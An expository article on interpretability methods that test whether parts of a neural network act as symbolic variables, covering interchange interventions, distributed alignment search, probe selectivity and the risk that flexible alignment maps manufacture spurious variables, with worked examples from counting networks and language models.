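# When a Neural Network's Internal Features May Be Read as Discrete Symbolic Variables

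## What it means to treat part of a network as a symbolic variable

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until the outputs match a set of examples. Training doesn't explain how the finished network works, and the field of interpretability tries to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its roots to 1980s studies of how networks spread a concept over many units.

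Interpretability researchers often say that part of a network "is" a count, the subject of a sentence or a day of the week, much as a programmer says that a program keeps a count in a variable. This treats the part as a symbolic variable, which is a named slot in a short program called a symbolic algorithm. The slot holds one of a set of distinct values, and the program reads and updates it by explicit rules. A trained network has only lists of numbers and no labelled slots, so describing part of it as a variable is a hypothesis about what those numbers do. If the hypothesis is right, people can use it to predict how the network will behave on new inputs and to change that behaviour deliberately.

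### Hidden states, neurons and subspaces

A network processes its input in stages called layers, and processes text one position at a time. The hidden state is the list of numbers (a vector) that the network holds at one layer and one position. Each number is a neuron.

Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity, and many concepts have no neuron of their own. We therefore can't interpret a network simply by assigning one meaning to each neuron, although early studies did find single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, as Barez and colleagues recount.

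A network's hidden state can encode a variable that no single neuron encodes. Suppose a network stores a count *c* and a phase *p* in two neurons, with *a* = *c* + *p* and *b* = *c* − *p*. When the count is 3 and the phase is 1, the neurons have values 4 and 2. When the count is 5 and the phase is 0, both have value 5. Copying only neuron *a* from the second state into the first gives 5 and 2, which corresponds to a count of 3.5 and a phase of 1.5, matching neither state. Copying the sum *a* + *b* while keeping the difference fixed gives 6 and 4, which changes the count to 5 and leaves the phase at 1. The count is therefore encoded along a direction that involves both neurons. Such directions span a subspace, and most serious proposals about variables in networks concern subspaces.

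In the loose sense, a feature is a property of the input or the computation that part of the hidden state encodes. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly as a geometric structure in the hidden state that both predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour associated with it. The loose sense is more useful for judging evidence because it leaves open whether the network uses the property it encodes.

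Testing whether part of a network acts as a symbolic variable requires an intervention. The researcher overwrites part of a hidden state while the network is running, lets the remaining computation proceed and looks at the output. Often the new values are the ones the same part of the network produced for a different input, and this kind of swap is called an interchange intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that such access is unusual. A neuroscientist can record and alter only a little of a brain, whereas someone studying an artificial network can read and overwrite every number, limited only by computing power.

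### A counting task and three programs for it

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) gave small networks a task simple enough that the candidate programs can be written out in full. The network receives a start marker, then between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens (a token is one item in a sequence), then a trigger token. It must output exactly as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end marker. Nothing in the training data names a number, and the network is trained only to predict the next token. It has to extract quantity because the predictions after the trigger depend on it. The task is based on an experiment with people whose language lacks exact number words.

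The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could still handle them. A trial counted as correct only if every response token and the end marker were correct, and the networks reached over 99% accuracy before the analysis began. The main version of the task has three kinds of demonstration token and one separate response token. Another version uses the same token for both.

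Some of the networks were recurrent. They carry a single hidden state from each token to the next, and that state must contain everything they retain about earlier tokens. Others were transformers, the architecture behind current language models, which can access all earlier tokens at every step.

Three programs solve the task. Each also keeps track of whether the trigger has come.

- **Up-Down** keeps one number, the Count. It adds 1 for each demonstration token and subtracts 1 for each response token. After the trigger, it stops when the Count reaches 0.
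- **Up-Up** keeps two numbers. The Demo Count rises during the demonstration and then stays put, while the Resp Count rises with each response. The program stops when the two are equal.
- **The re-adding program** keeps no running total. At every step it goes back over all the tokens so far, gives each demonstration token a value of +1 and each response token a value of −1, and sums them. After the trigger, it stops when the sum is 0.

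The three programs give identical outputs on every ordinary sequence, so testing a network's outputs on these sequences cannot show which program describes it, but an intervention can. Suppose one run has received four demonstration tokens and no trigger, while a second has received one demonstration token and the trigger, has given its one response, and is about to stop. We then copy a variable from the first run into the second. In Up-Down, the Count changes from 0 to 4, and four more responses follow. In Up-Up, the Demo Count changes from 1 to 4 while the Resp Count stays at 1, so three more responses follow. The re-adding program stores no total, so we can copy only the value of the latest token, which changes from −1 to +1. The sum becomes 2, and two more responses follow.

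The tests still cannot distinguish programs that differ only in bookkeeping. A version of Up-Down that adds 1 and then subtracts it at every step would pass the same tests, and Grant and colleagues do not try to tell such versions apart.

### Five claims in one sentence

When a researcher says that a subspace in one of these networks "is the count", they could mean one or more of the following.

1. **Decoding.** An observer can work out the count from the numbers in the subspace.
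2. **Use.** The network's output depends on the information about the count that the subspace carries.
3. **Role.** Changing the subspace has the effects that changing the Count has in a particular program.
4. **Discreteness.** The subspace has a separate state for each whole number, and differences within a state make no difference to what the network does.
5. **Name.** "Count" is the right word for what the subspace tracks, as opposed to some other quantity that usually goes along with it.

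Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with the word "representation". *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a 2024 Perspective, divides representation into four kinds of relation between a stimulus feature, a neural response and its later effects, and notes that few studies give evidence for all four. Strong evidence tends to come from several studies together.

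**Decoding** is the easiest claim to support. A researcher fits a probe, a small model that predicts the count from the hidden state, and checks it on inputs it was not fitted to. Success shows that the hidden state carries information about the count. By that standard, representation is very common. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that a person's heart rate would represent their level of excitement. A simple probe also tests whether the information is in a convenient format. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. If a linear probe (a weighted sum of the neurons) can read off the count, a later layer could too, though it may not.

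Decoding is enough for someone who only wants to monitor a network, at least while the inputs resemble those the probe was fitted to. Problems arise when they try to control the network by changing its activations along the probe's direction.

Establishing **use** therefore requires interventions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer image model to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a linear probe at the positions holding a shape recovered the total with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the hidden states at those positions did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly, but copying the hidden state of one shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the recipient image already had a shape in that position. With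 more shapes, the copied states moved the answer towards the source image's total but did not reliably reproduce it. So a poor probe result does not rule out use, and the five claims do not form a sequence in which each includes the one before it.

Other papers find similar gaps between decoding and causation. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target but picked out directions that failed under intervention. In a toy transformer, this happened even when the probe was trained on every possible input. Penalising large weights mostly fixed the problem, but the recommended way to set the penalty is to run interventions and keep the setting that works best. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthful and deceptive answers and concluded that many of the features the probe relied on reflected the behaviour but did not drive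 it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were informative in two image-and-text models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but intervening along a single direction worked only in Chameleon-7B.

In one counting network with 20 neurons, two neurons appeared by eye to follow the count closely, but swapping both produced the behaviour expected under Up-Down in only about 40% of trials.

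**Role** requires more than an effect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the city but is not being used as a map when someone mops up spilled milk with it. Similarly, a network could use a count for something other than deciding when to stop, such as recognising that a sequence is unusually long.

One common test of whether a network uses some information is to remove it and check whether performance falls. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this test in its definition of a representation. The test cannot establish what role the information plays. Removing the Count in Up-Down, the Demo Count in Up-Up or the token values in the re-adding program will make each program stop in the wrong place, so the test can't distinguish them. To establish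 the role, a researcher has to put in a different value and check that the network gives the *specific* wrong answer that role implies. The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The network may add the first two and then the third, but correct sums can't show whether it does. For the input 1, 3, 5 the partial sum is 4, and for 4, 5, 6 it is 9. If some part of the hidden state holds the partial sum, copying that part from the second run into the first should give 9 + 5 = 14. That result would support the hypothesis for one pair of inputs, but the hypothesis has to hold for the other pairs too.

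Geiger and colleagues state the general requirement as an equation:

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the program, *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the program. The function τ translates network states into program states. For every intervention in an agreed set, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the program and running that. The definition depends heavily on which translations one allows, and with no restriction it is far too easy to satisfy.

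Someone who has shown that a network uses a variable but assumes the wrong role for it will mispredict the effect of an intervention. For example, they will expect four extra responses if they assume the network works like Up-Down, but it will give three if it works like Up-Up. Confirming the role still doesn't guarantee control in new settings. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can work on one task or model and fail on another even when researchers have correctly identified the mechanism.

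A successful swap does not show that the network's count is **discrete**. The hidden state's entries can take intermediate values, but a swap only copies a state from one real sequence into another, and every real sequence has a whole number of tokens. Swaps therefore don't test what lies between 3 and 4. If the variable is discrete, a small change to the state leaves behaviour unchanged until the state crosses into the next number. If it is graded, the same change may already make the network more likely to stop early, and errors may grow with the size of the numbers. A researcher who wrongly assumes discreteness, an easy mistake because the program's Count is a whole number by definition, will expect errors to be unrelated to quantity and small disturbances to be harmless.

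In an earlier workshop paper, *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count*, Grant, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported "consistent, discrete representations of numbers" but also concluded that such variables are graded. The second claim referred to training, during which the representations kept changing even after the network solved the task consistently. A variable can change in this way without having in-between values at any given moment.

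**The name** given to a variable can be wrong even when the rest of the interpretation is right. In the basic counting task, the third demonstration token always comes third after the start marker, so a variable that tracks position behaves just like one that tracks quantity. To distinguish the two, Grant and colleagues trained some transformers on sequences that also contained "void" tokens, which take up a position but do not add to the count. A network that relies on position would miscount these sequences, and a researcher who had called its variable a count would not predict the error. Even within Up-Down, "how many objects were shown" describes the Count only during the demonstration, when it equals the number of tokens seen so far. During the response, it equals the number still to be produced.

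Baker and colleagues argue that correlations alone cannot determine a single name for what a state represents. Their example is cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell's activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. Geiger and colleagues add a helpful condition, that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. Suppose a researcher sets the Count to 5 after three demonstration tokens and the network gives five responses. Calling this a miscount assumes that the variable's function is to track quantity, which has to be shown on inputs that separate quantity from the properties that usually vary with it. Some of what a network tracks may also have no ordinary name, and the nearest human word will then fit the familiar examples but mislead on the rest.

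## Testing a proposed variable by swapping activations

Testing the role of a variable by swapping takes five steps, shown here for the counting task and the Up-Down program.

1. Write out the program, with every variable and the rule that updates it. Up-Down has a Count and a Phase, which records whether the trigger has come.
2. Choose where in the network to look. A recurrent network leaves little choice, because it has a single hidden state. In a transformer, the researcher has to pick a layer and a position as well as a subspace.
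3. Take two inputs, a target and a source, and compute what the program would output for the target if a variable took its value from the source. In the earlier example, the target run was about to stop with a Count of 0 and the source run had a Count of 4, so the target run should give four more responses and then the end marker. This is the program's counterfactual output.
4. Copy the proposed subspace from the source run's hidden state into the target run's hidden state, and let the network continue from there.
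5. Compare the network's output with the program's, and repeat for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps after which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Grant and colleagues used pairs like this one and counted a swap as successful only if the network got every remaining response token and the end marker right. In this example, the source is still counting up while the target is counting down, so swaps of this kind can succeed consistently only if the network stores the count in the same subspace in both phases.

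Each variable in the program needs its own test. If the researcher copies the Phase between the same two runs instead, the Count stays at 0 but the program returns to the demonstration. The network should then resume producing demonstration tokens, and if one more comes before the trigger, it should give exactly one response.

### From single swaps to causal abstraction

Causal abstraction requires that matching interventions on the network and the program have matching effects. A researcher could check this completely in a small enough case. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) how this would work for a network that adds three digits. If copying the partial sum and copying the third digit both give the program's answer for every pair of inputs, the program is an abstraction of the network. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million ordered pairs,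 few enough for a computer to run.

Most tasks are too large for this. With three kinds of demonstration token, a demonstration of length 20 can already take about 3.5 billion forms. Researchers therefore test a sample of pairs and report an average:

IIA = average over pairs (*b*, *s*) of 1[*L*(*b*; subspace from *s*) = *H*(*b*; variable from *s*)]

Here *b* is the target input and *s* the source input. *L* is the network's output on *b* after the swap, translated into the program's terms, and *H* is the program's output on *b* after the matching change. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they differ. If the source and target are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction*. This is the easiest version of the test, and all three counting programs pass it.

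The same paper translates each hidden state of the subspace into the value that the program's variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same state but different values of the variable, no translation exists and the proposed match fails. States that no input produces get no value, so swaps provide no evidence about them.

### Why a probe cannot replace a swap

Training a probe usually takes less compute than running thousands of swaps. But a network may not use information that a probe can easily decode, as the image model that counted black shapes showed. A more basic problem is that the probe is itself a trained model. With enough capacity and data, it can learn almost any labelling of the inputs, provided that the hidden state still distinguishes them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned and be weak evidence of how the network organises the information.

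In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model released in 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

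A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real labels right, but also 92.8% of the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random labels to 80.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones.

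Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to access there.

Control tasks assume that the hidden states contain no information about the random labels, so any success at predicting those labels comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The assumption does look doubtful, because each random label depends only on the word's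 identity, which hidden states usually encode.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

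Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses what the probe decodes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct an example with three hidden neurons. Given the numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, neuron A holds *i* + *j*, neuron B holds *i* + *j* + *k* and neuron C holds *k*. The output equals B and doesn't depend on A or C. A probe can decode the partial sum *i* + *j* from A without error. Suppose the target input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the network used the partial sum in A, copying A's value from the source run into the target run would change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

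### Learning which subspace to swap

Choosing the subspace is often the hardest step. A researcher could try one group of neurons after another, but the number of groups grows very quickly, and the search would miss a variable whose direction cuts across neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the subspace instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, look for a rotation of the hidden state after which the variable has a few coordinates to itself. The swap is then:

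*h*′ = *Q*⁻¹((*I* − *D*)*Qh*ₜ + *DQh*ₛ)

The vectors *h*ₜ and *h*ₛ are the hidden states of the target and the source. The matrix *Q* rotates a state into the new coordinates. *D* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for every other coordinate, so *D* selects the variable and *I* − *D* selects the rest. After the two parts are added, *Q*⁻¹ rotates the sum back into the network's original coordinates.

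Two neurons are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the count lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the phase along (−0.8, 0.6), with −1 for the demonstration and +1 for the response. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles, so they can serve as the rows of *Q*. The hidden states are:

- target (count 3, phase −1): 3 × (0.6, 0.8) − 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (2.6, 1.8)
- source (count 5, phase +1): 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (2.2, 4.6)

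Multiplying by *Q* recovers (3, −1) and (5, 1). Copying the first coordinate turns the target into (5, −1), and rotating back gives (3.8, 3.4). The swap changes both neurons but not the phase.

Copying only neuron 1 again mixes the two variables, giving (2.2, 1.8), which corresponds to a count of 2.76 and a phase of −0.68. Copying only neuron 2 gives (2.6, 4.6). The count is then 5.24, close to the right value, but the phase changes from −1 to 0.68, so the network may behave as if the trigger had come.

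Because the source's count is 2 higher, the count swap simply adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the target and leaves everything else alone. A researcher therefore needs only the directions to be swapped, not the rest of the rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to a Llama language model and learns *k* directions in a hidden state of *d* numbers, with *k* smaller than *d*.

To find the directions, DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation, makes swaps and compares the network's outputs with the program's counterfactual outputs. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the two sets of outputs closer, while the network and the program stay fixed. Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 swaps and used separate swaps for validation and testing. This form of DAS does not learn how many coordinates the variable needs, so for the main recurrent networks, whose hidden vectors had 128 numbers,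 the researchers tried subspaces of 16 and 64 coordinates and kept the better one.

The choice of axes can reverse the conclusion of a swap test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe a two-neuron network that computes whether both of its inputs are true. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (false, true), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (true, true). Copying the first input's value from the (true, true) run into the (false, true) run should change the output to "true". Copying neuron 1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output stays "false". If we undo the rotation, copy the first value and then rotate back, the result is 0.08 and the output becomes "true". A researcher who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable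 for its first input.

### Which program the counting networks match

Grant and colleagues ran DAS on two standard kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, with five networks of each kind for every version of the task. On the main version, the IIAs were:

| Variable swapped | Program | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Up-Down | 0.946 | 0.993 |
| Phase | Up-Down | 0.937 | 0.991 |
| Demo Count | Up-Up | 0.481 | 0.542 |
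| Resp Count | Up-Up | 0.417 | 0.537 |

Both kinds of network match Up-Down far better than Up-Up. The Up-Up scores are well above zero, but a network that worked exactly like Up-Down would also pass some of the Up-Up tests. While the source and the target are both still in the demonstration, the Demo Count equals the Count, so both programs predict the same continuation. Their predictions differ when one run has already started to respond. Comparing the two programs' scores is therefore more informative than considering either score alone.

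The result depends on details of the task. When a single token served as both demonstration and response, the LSTMs still matched Up-Down, with an IIA of 0.958 for the Count. The GRUs' score dropped to 0.370, and their Up-Up scores were also low, at 0.250 for the Demo Count and 0.402 for the Resp Count. A plot of one GRU's hidden states suggested another program, which resets its progress at the trigger and then advances in steps whose size depends on the number of objects. That program reached only 0.581. The GRUs solved the task, so they must track quantity somehow, but none of these programs describes how they do it well when the alignment map is a rotation. More flexible alignment maps raised the GRUs' Up-Down scores above 0.95 but also made it harder to tell the programs apart.

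Swapping individual neurons worked much worse. For the two neurons that seemed to follow the count in a 20-neuron LSTM, the IIA was only 0.399. The errors had no regular pattern, such as always being one too many, that would have suggested a nearly correct variable. When the researchers mapped the count and the phase back onto the neurons of a network this size, many neurons contributed to both. So two neurons can correlate with the count while carrying only part of it, along with part of the phase.

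When Grant and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers, by contrast, DAS found almost no sign of the Count in the hidden states after the first layer. The IIA was 0.111 for transformers without explicit information about token positions and 0.127 for those with it. Some of this accuracy may come from pairs of inputs that already share a Count, where a swap with no effect still gives the predicted output.

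A low DAS score might only mean that the search missed the right subspace. To rule this out, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the latest token, which would transfer a running count stored in any subspace of it. They did this in the transformers with position information, with both the source and the target at a response token. The score is the share of trials in which the network continued with the target's *original* output, so a high score means the swap usually had no effect. The score was 0.964, and 0.949 in transformers trained on sequences with void tokens.

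After the first layer, only the second layer's attention can still move information between positions, so a running count that later tokens relied on would have to be in the hidden state at that point. Replacing the state would then change how many responses followed. It did not, so the networks did not carry a running count from token to token. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer that updates a total one token at a time needs an attention layer for every update, assuming that each update requires the previous total to be present already. A two-layer network therefore has far too few layers to count to 20 this way.

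The re-adding program fits these transformers better. Swapping the value of the latest token gave an IIA of 0.800 in the transformers with position information. Grant and colleagues suspected that these networks solved the task partly by using position. Consistent with this, the score rose to 0.935 in networks trained with void tokens, where position is a poor guide to quantity. They tested the summing mechanism more directly in a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified task. Adding or subtracting one token's contribution to the attention sum moved the stopping point as predicted in every trial.

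Replacing the whole state would have been poor evidence *for* a count, because a recurrent network that receives another run's entire state will continue as that run would have, whatever variables it uses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) calls replacement of the full vector "a rather crude baseline", because one hidden state is likely to carry many variables. A swap supports a claim about one variable only if it changes that variable and leaves the others unchanged.

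### How high the score has to be

No particular IIA marks the point at which a network has a variable. Strict causal abstraction either holds or fails, and trained networks rarely meet it exactly, so researchers use a graded version called approximate abstraction. Under the definition from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the researcher chooses how to measure the similarity between the network's translated result and the program's result, how often each intervention occurs, and how to combine the similarities into one number. The program is an approximate abstraction if that number clears a cutoff, which the researcher also chooses. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, and the similarities are averaged.

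They illustrate the idea by using a program that adds only multiples of ten to approximate one that adds any whole numbers. For 17 and 25, the simpler program rounds each number down first and gets 10 + 20 = 30, whereas the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. It is wrong by 10 whenever the units digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. Its average error is 4.5, its worst error is 10, and it is right 55% of the time. It might be accurate enough for a rough budget but not for checking a bill.

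The same choices affect the results for the counting networks. IIA scores a network that stops one response too late the same as one that fails completely. Small counts also occur more often in the test data, because every long sequence passes through them. The GRUs made more errors as the numbers grew, so a different mix of numbers would have given a different average.

A score should also be compared with baselines, most obviously the score from guessing. In the main experiment of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, a small network received two pairs of objects and reported whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both contained equal objects or both contained unequal ones. With only two possible answers, an IIA of 0.50 is no better than chance. Lucky guesses are much rarer in the counting task because the whole continuation has to be right. Researchers should also calculate how often the program's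 counterfactual output matches the original output, since a swap with no effect passes in all those cases.

Other baselines change one part of the hypothesis at a time. For a program that first computes whether each pair is equal, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of the four-object network. The best groups of neurons from an exhaustive search reached 0.60, and the neurons closest to the learned subspaces reached 0.73. In the third layer, DAS scored about 0.50. An alternative program that stores the first object's identity scored between 0.49 and 0.55 with DAS, depending on the layer and settings. These comparisons show that the high score depended on the right program, the right layer and a subspace not aligned with individual neurons. However, the scores come from the swaps used to train the rotation, so they are weaker evidence than scores on new swaps would be.

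A network with random weights is another useful baseline, since it has learned nothing about the task. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), such networks often exceed an IIA of 0.8 when the alignment map is non-linear.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, recommend testing only on inputs that the network gets right. Otherwise a failed swap could mean either that the interpretation is wrong or that the network could not do the task. They suggest treating a near-perfect IIA as a sign that the hypothesis may be adequate, a chance-level IIA as a sign that the proposed location is uninformative, and scores in between as needing more work.

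Li and colleagues report an intermediate score from GPT-2, a small language model, which they fine-tuned to evaluate the formula (*A* and *B*) or *C*. At one location in the middle layers, a subspace seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. It behaved like the final answer mainly on inputs where "*A* and *B*" was false. On those inputs the answer equals *C*, so a subspace that tracked only *C* would also pass. Across all inputs, such a subspace would score about 0.81, close to the observed value. When the source's *C* is true, which happens half the time, the swap always gives the right answer. When it is false, the swap is right only if "*A* and *B*" has the same value in the target and the source, which happens in 62.5% of cases. An IIA of 0.78 can therefore come from a subspace that holds a variable other than the proposed one, and it would be a mistake to describe that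 subspace as a slightly noisy version of the final answer.

*PLOT* (2026) points out that a high IIA score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that IIA compares only final outputs, not the steps by which the program and the network reach them.

A subspace can reach a perfect IIA without holding the proposed variable itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence makes another true. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed program computes whether the first word entails the second and reverses the answer if the sentence contains a negation. In the ninth layer, swapping the entailment variable gave an IIA of 1.00. But when the researchers ran DAS again inside the subspace they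 had found, it split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace held the two words. Copying both from another input also copies the relation between them, which later layers could still compute. When the researchers looked for the first object's identity inside the equality subspace of the four-object network, they got an IIA of only 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance. That subspace held the result of a comparison the network had already made.

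## Ruling out variables created by the search method

A high IIA may reflect the search method more than the network. DAS adjusts its alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state, only to make swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts. This can succeed because the map isolates a variable that the network uses, or because it turns hidden states into whatever makes the network give the expected answer. A rotation has limited ability to do the latter, but a more flexible map can do it easily, which is why non-linear maps can find a program's variables in networks that have learned nothing.

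### How a map can create a variable

Suppose a network adds three digits without ever computing the sum of the first two. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, which the alignment map converts into two coordinates that each encode the whole input. The input 1, 3, 5 becomes (0.135, 0.135), and 4, 5, 6 becomes (0.456, 0.456). A researcher proposes that the first coordinate holds the partial sum. This is formally acceptable, because adding the first two decimal digits of 0.456 gives the partial sum, 9.

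Copying the first coordinate from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5 gives (0.456, 0.135). No real input produces two different codes, so the map can convert this pair back into any hidden state not already assigned to another pair. The program predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so we choose a state from which the network outputs 14, such as one very close to the state for 4, 5, 5, and the swap succeeds. We can do the same for all 999,000 mismatched pairs that the 1,000 inputs give. IIA will then be 1.00, even though the network never computes a partial sum.

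The same method works for a program that adds the last two digits first. That program predicts 1 + 11 = 12 for this swap, so we choose a state from which the network outputs 12. We changed only the map, not the network, and the map amounts to a lookup table of the program's answers.

Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel prove a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Any program that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, as judged by swaps between real inputs, provided that the alignment map can be any invertible function and five assumptions hold:

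1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list. This is true of text and digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. Different inputs have different hidden states at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some hidden state makes the network rank it strictly first. Models with large vocabularies can violate this in theory but seem to do so rarely in practice.
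4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the program's variables in the order in which the program computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Countably many inputs produce countably many hidden states, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. Each coordinate can therefore carry a separate code for every hidden state, and by the second assumption that code identifies the input. After a swap, the coordinates together identify both the source and the target, which determines what the program would output. By the third assumption, some hidden state produces this output. Because the network is continuous, small changes to that state leave the output the same, so uncountably many states would work. Swaps create only countably many combinations of coordinates, so an unused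 state is always available and the map stays invertible. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, where the network's output has to match the program's.

With no limit on the map, then, a successful match gives no information about which correct program describes the network. Requiring each variable to have its own part of the re-expressed state doesn't help, because the construction already gives each variable a separate coordinate, and every coordinate contains the entire input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a network and a program can agree under all matching interventions, but this agreement doesn't determine where in the network each variable is.

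The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but finding that map would require complete knowledge of both the network and the program, and Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of swaps will find such a map, or that the map will work on new inputs. It also doesn't apply to rotations. We can't adjust a rotation separately for each pair of inputs, because where it sends the axes determines where it sends every hidden state. Finally, the theorem is not evidence that any particular network lacks a variable, since a network that does compute the partial sum would satisfy it too.

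### Perfect scores in untrained networks

To test whether ordinary training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The simplest leaves the hidden state unchanged, and they search for the best set of individual neurons. The second is the kind DAS uses. The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of hidden states and becomes more powerful with more layers or units. The researchers measured IIA on swaps not used to train the maps.

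One test used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The task was indirect object identification. The model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed program has a single variable, which records whether the first or second person named is the giver, and the program outputs the other person's name. If the variable's value is replaced with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver, the answer here should change to "Kristi".

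Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with the non-linear map, IIA was 1.00 for untrained models of every size. These models have random weights and can't complete the sentence correctly. However, they give different sentences different hidden states, and their later layers will output either name if given a suitable hidden state in the middle layer. The map, a neural network trained on the program's answers, can learn to supply the hidden state that produces the program's answer. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

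The researchers also tracked IIA as the 410-million-parameter model trained. The model began to master the task only at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers reached near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached it only as training advanced, and the orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. So a much simpler map is enough to reach near-perfect IIA in the trained model than in the untrained one.

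The other main test again used the network that compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the equality variables had been easy to find in the first layer but very hard to find in the third. A ten-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so whether the variables seem to disappear in later layers depends on which map the researcher uses. In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 0.80 (chance is 0.50) in the best of five runs. Here too, simpler maps did better as training went on.

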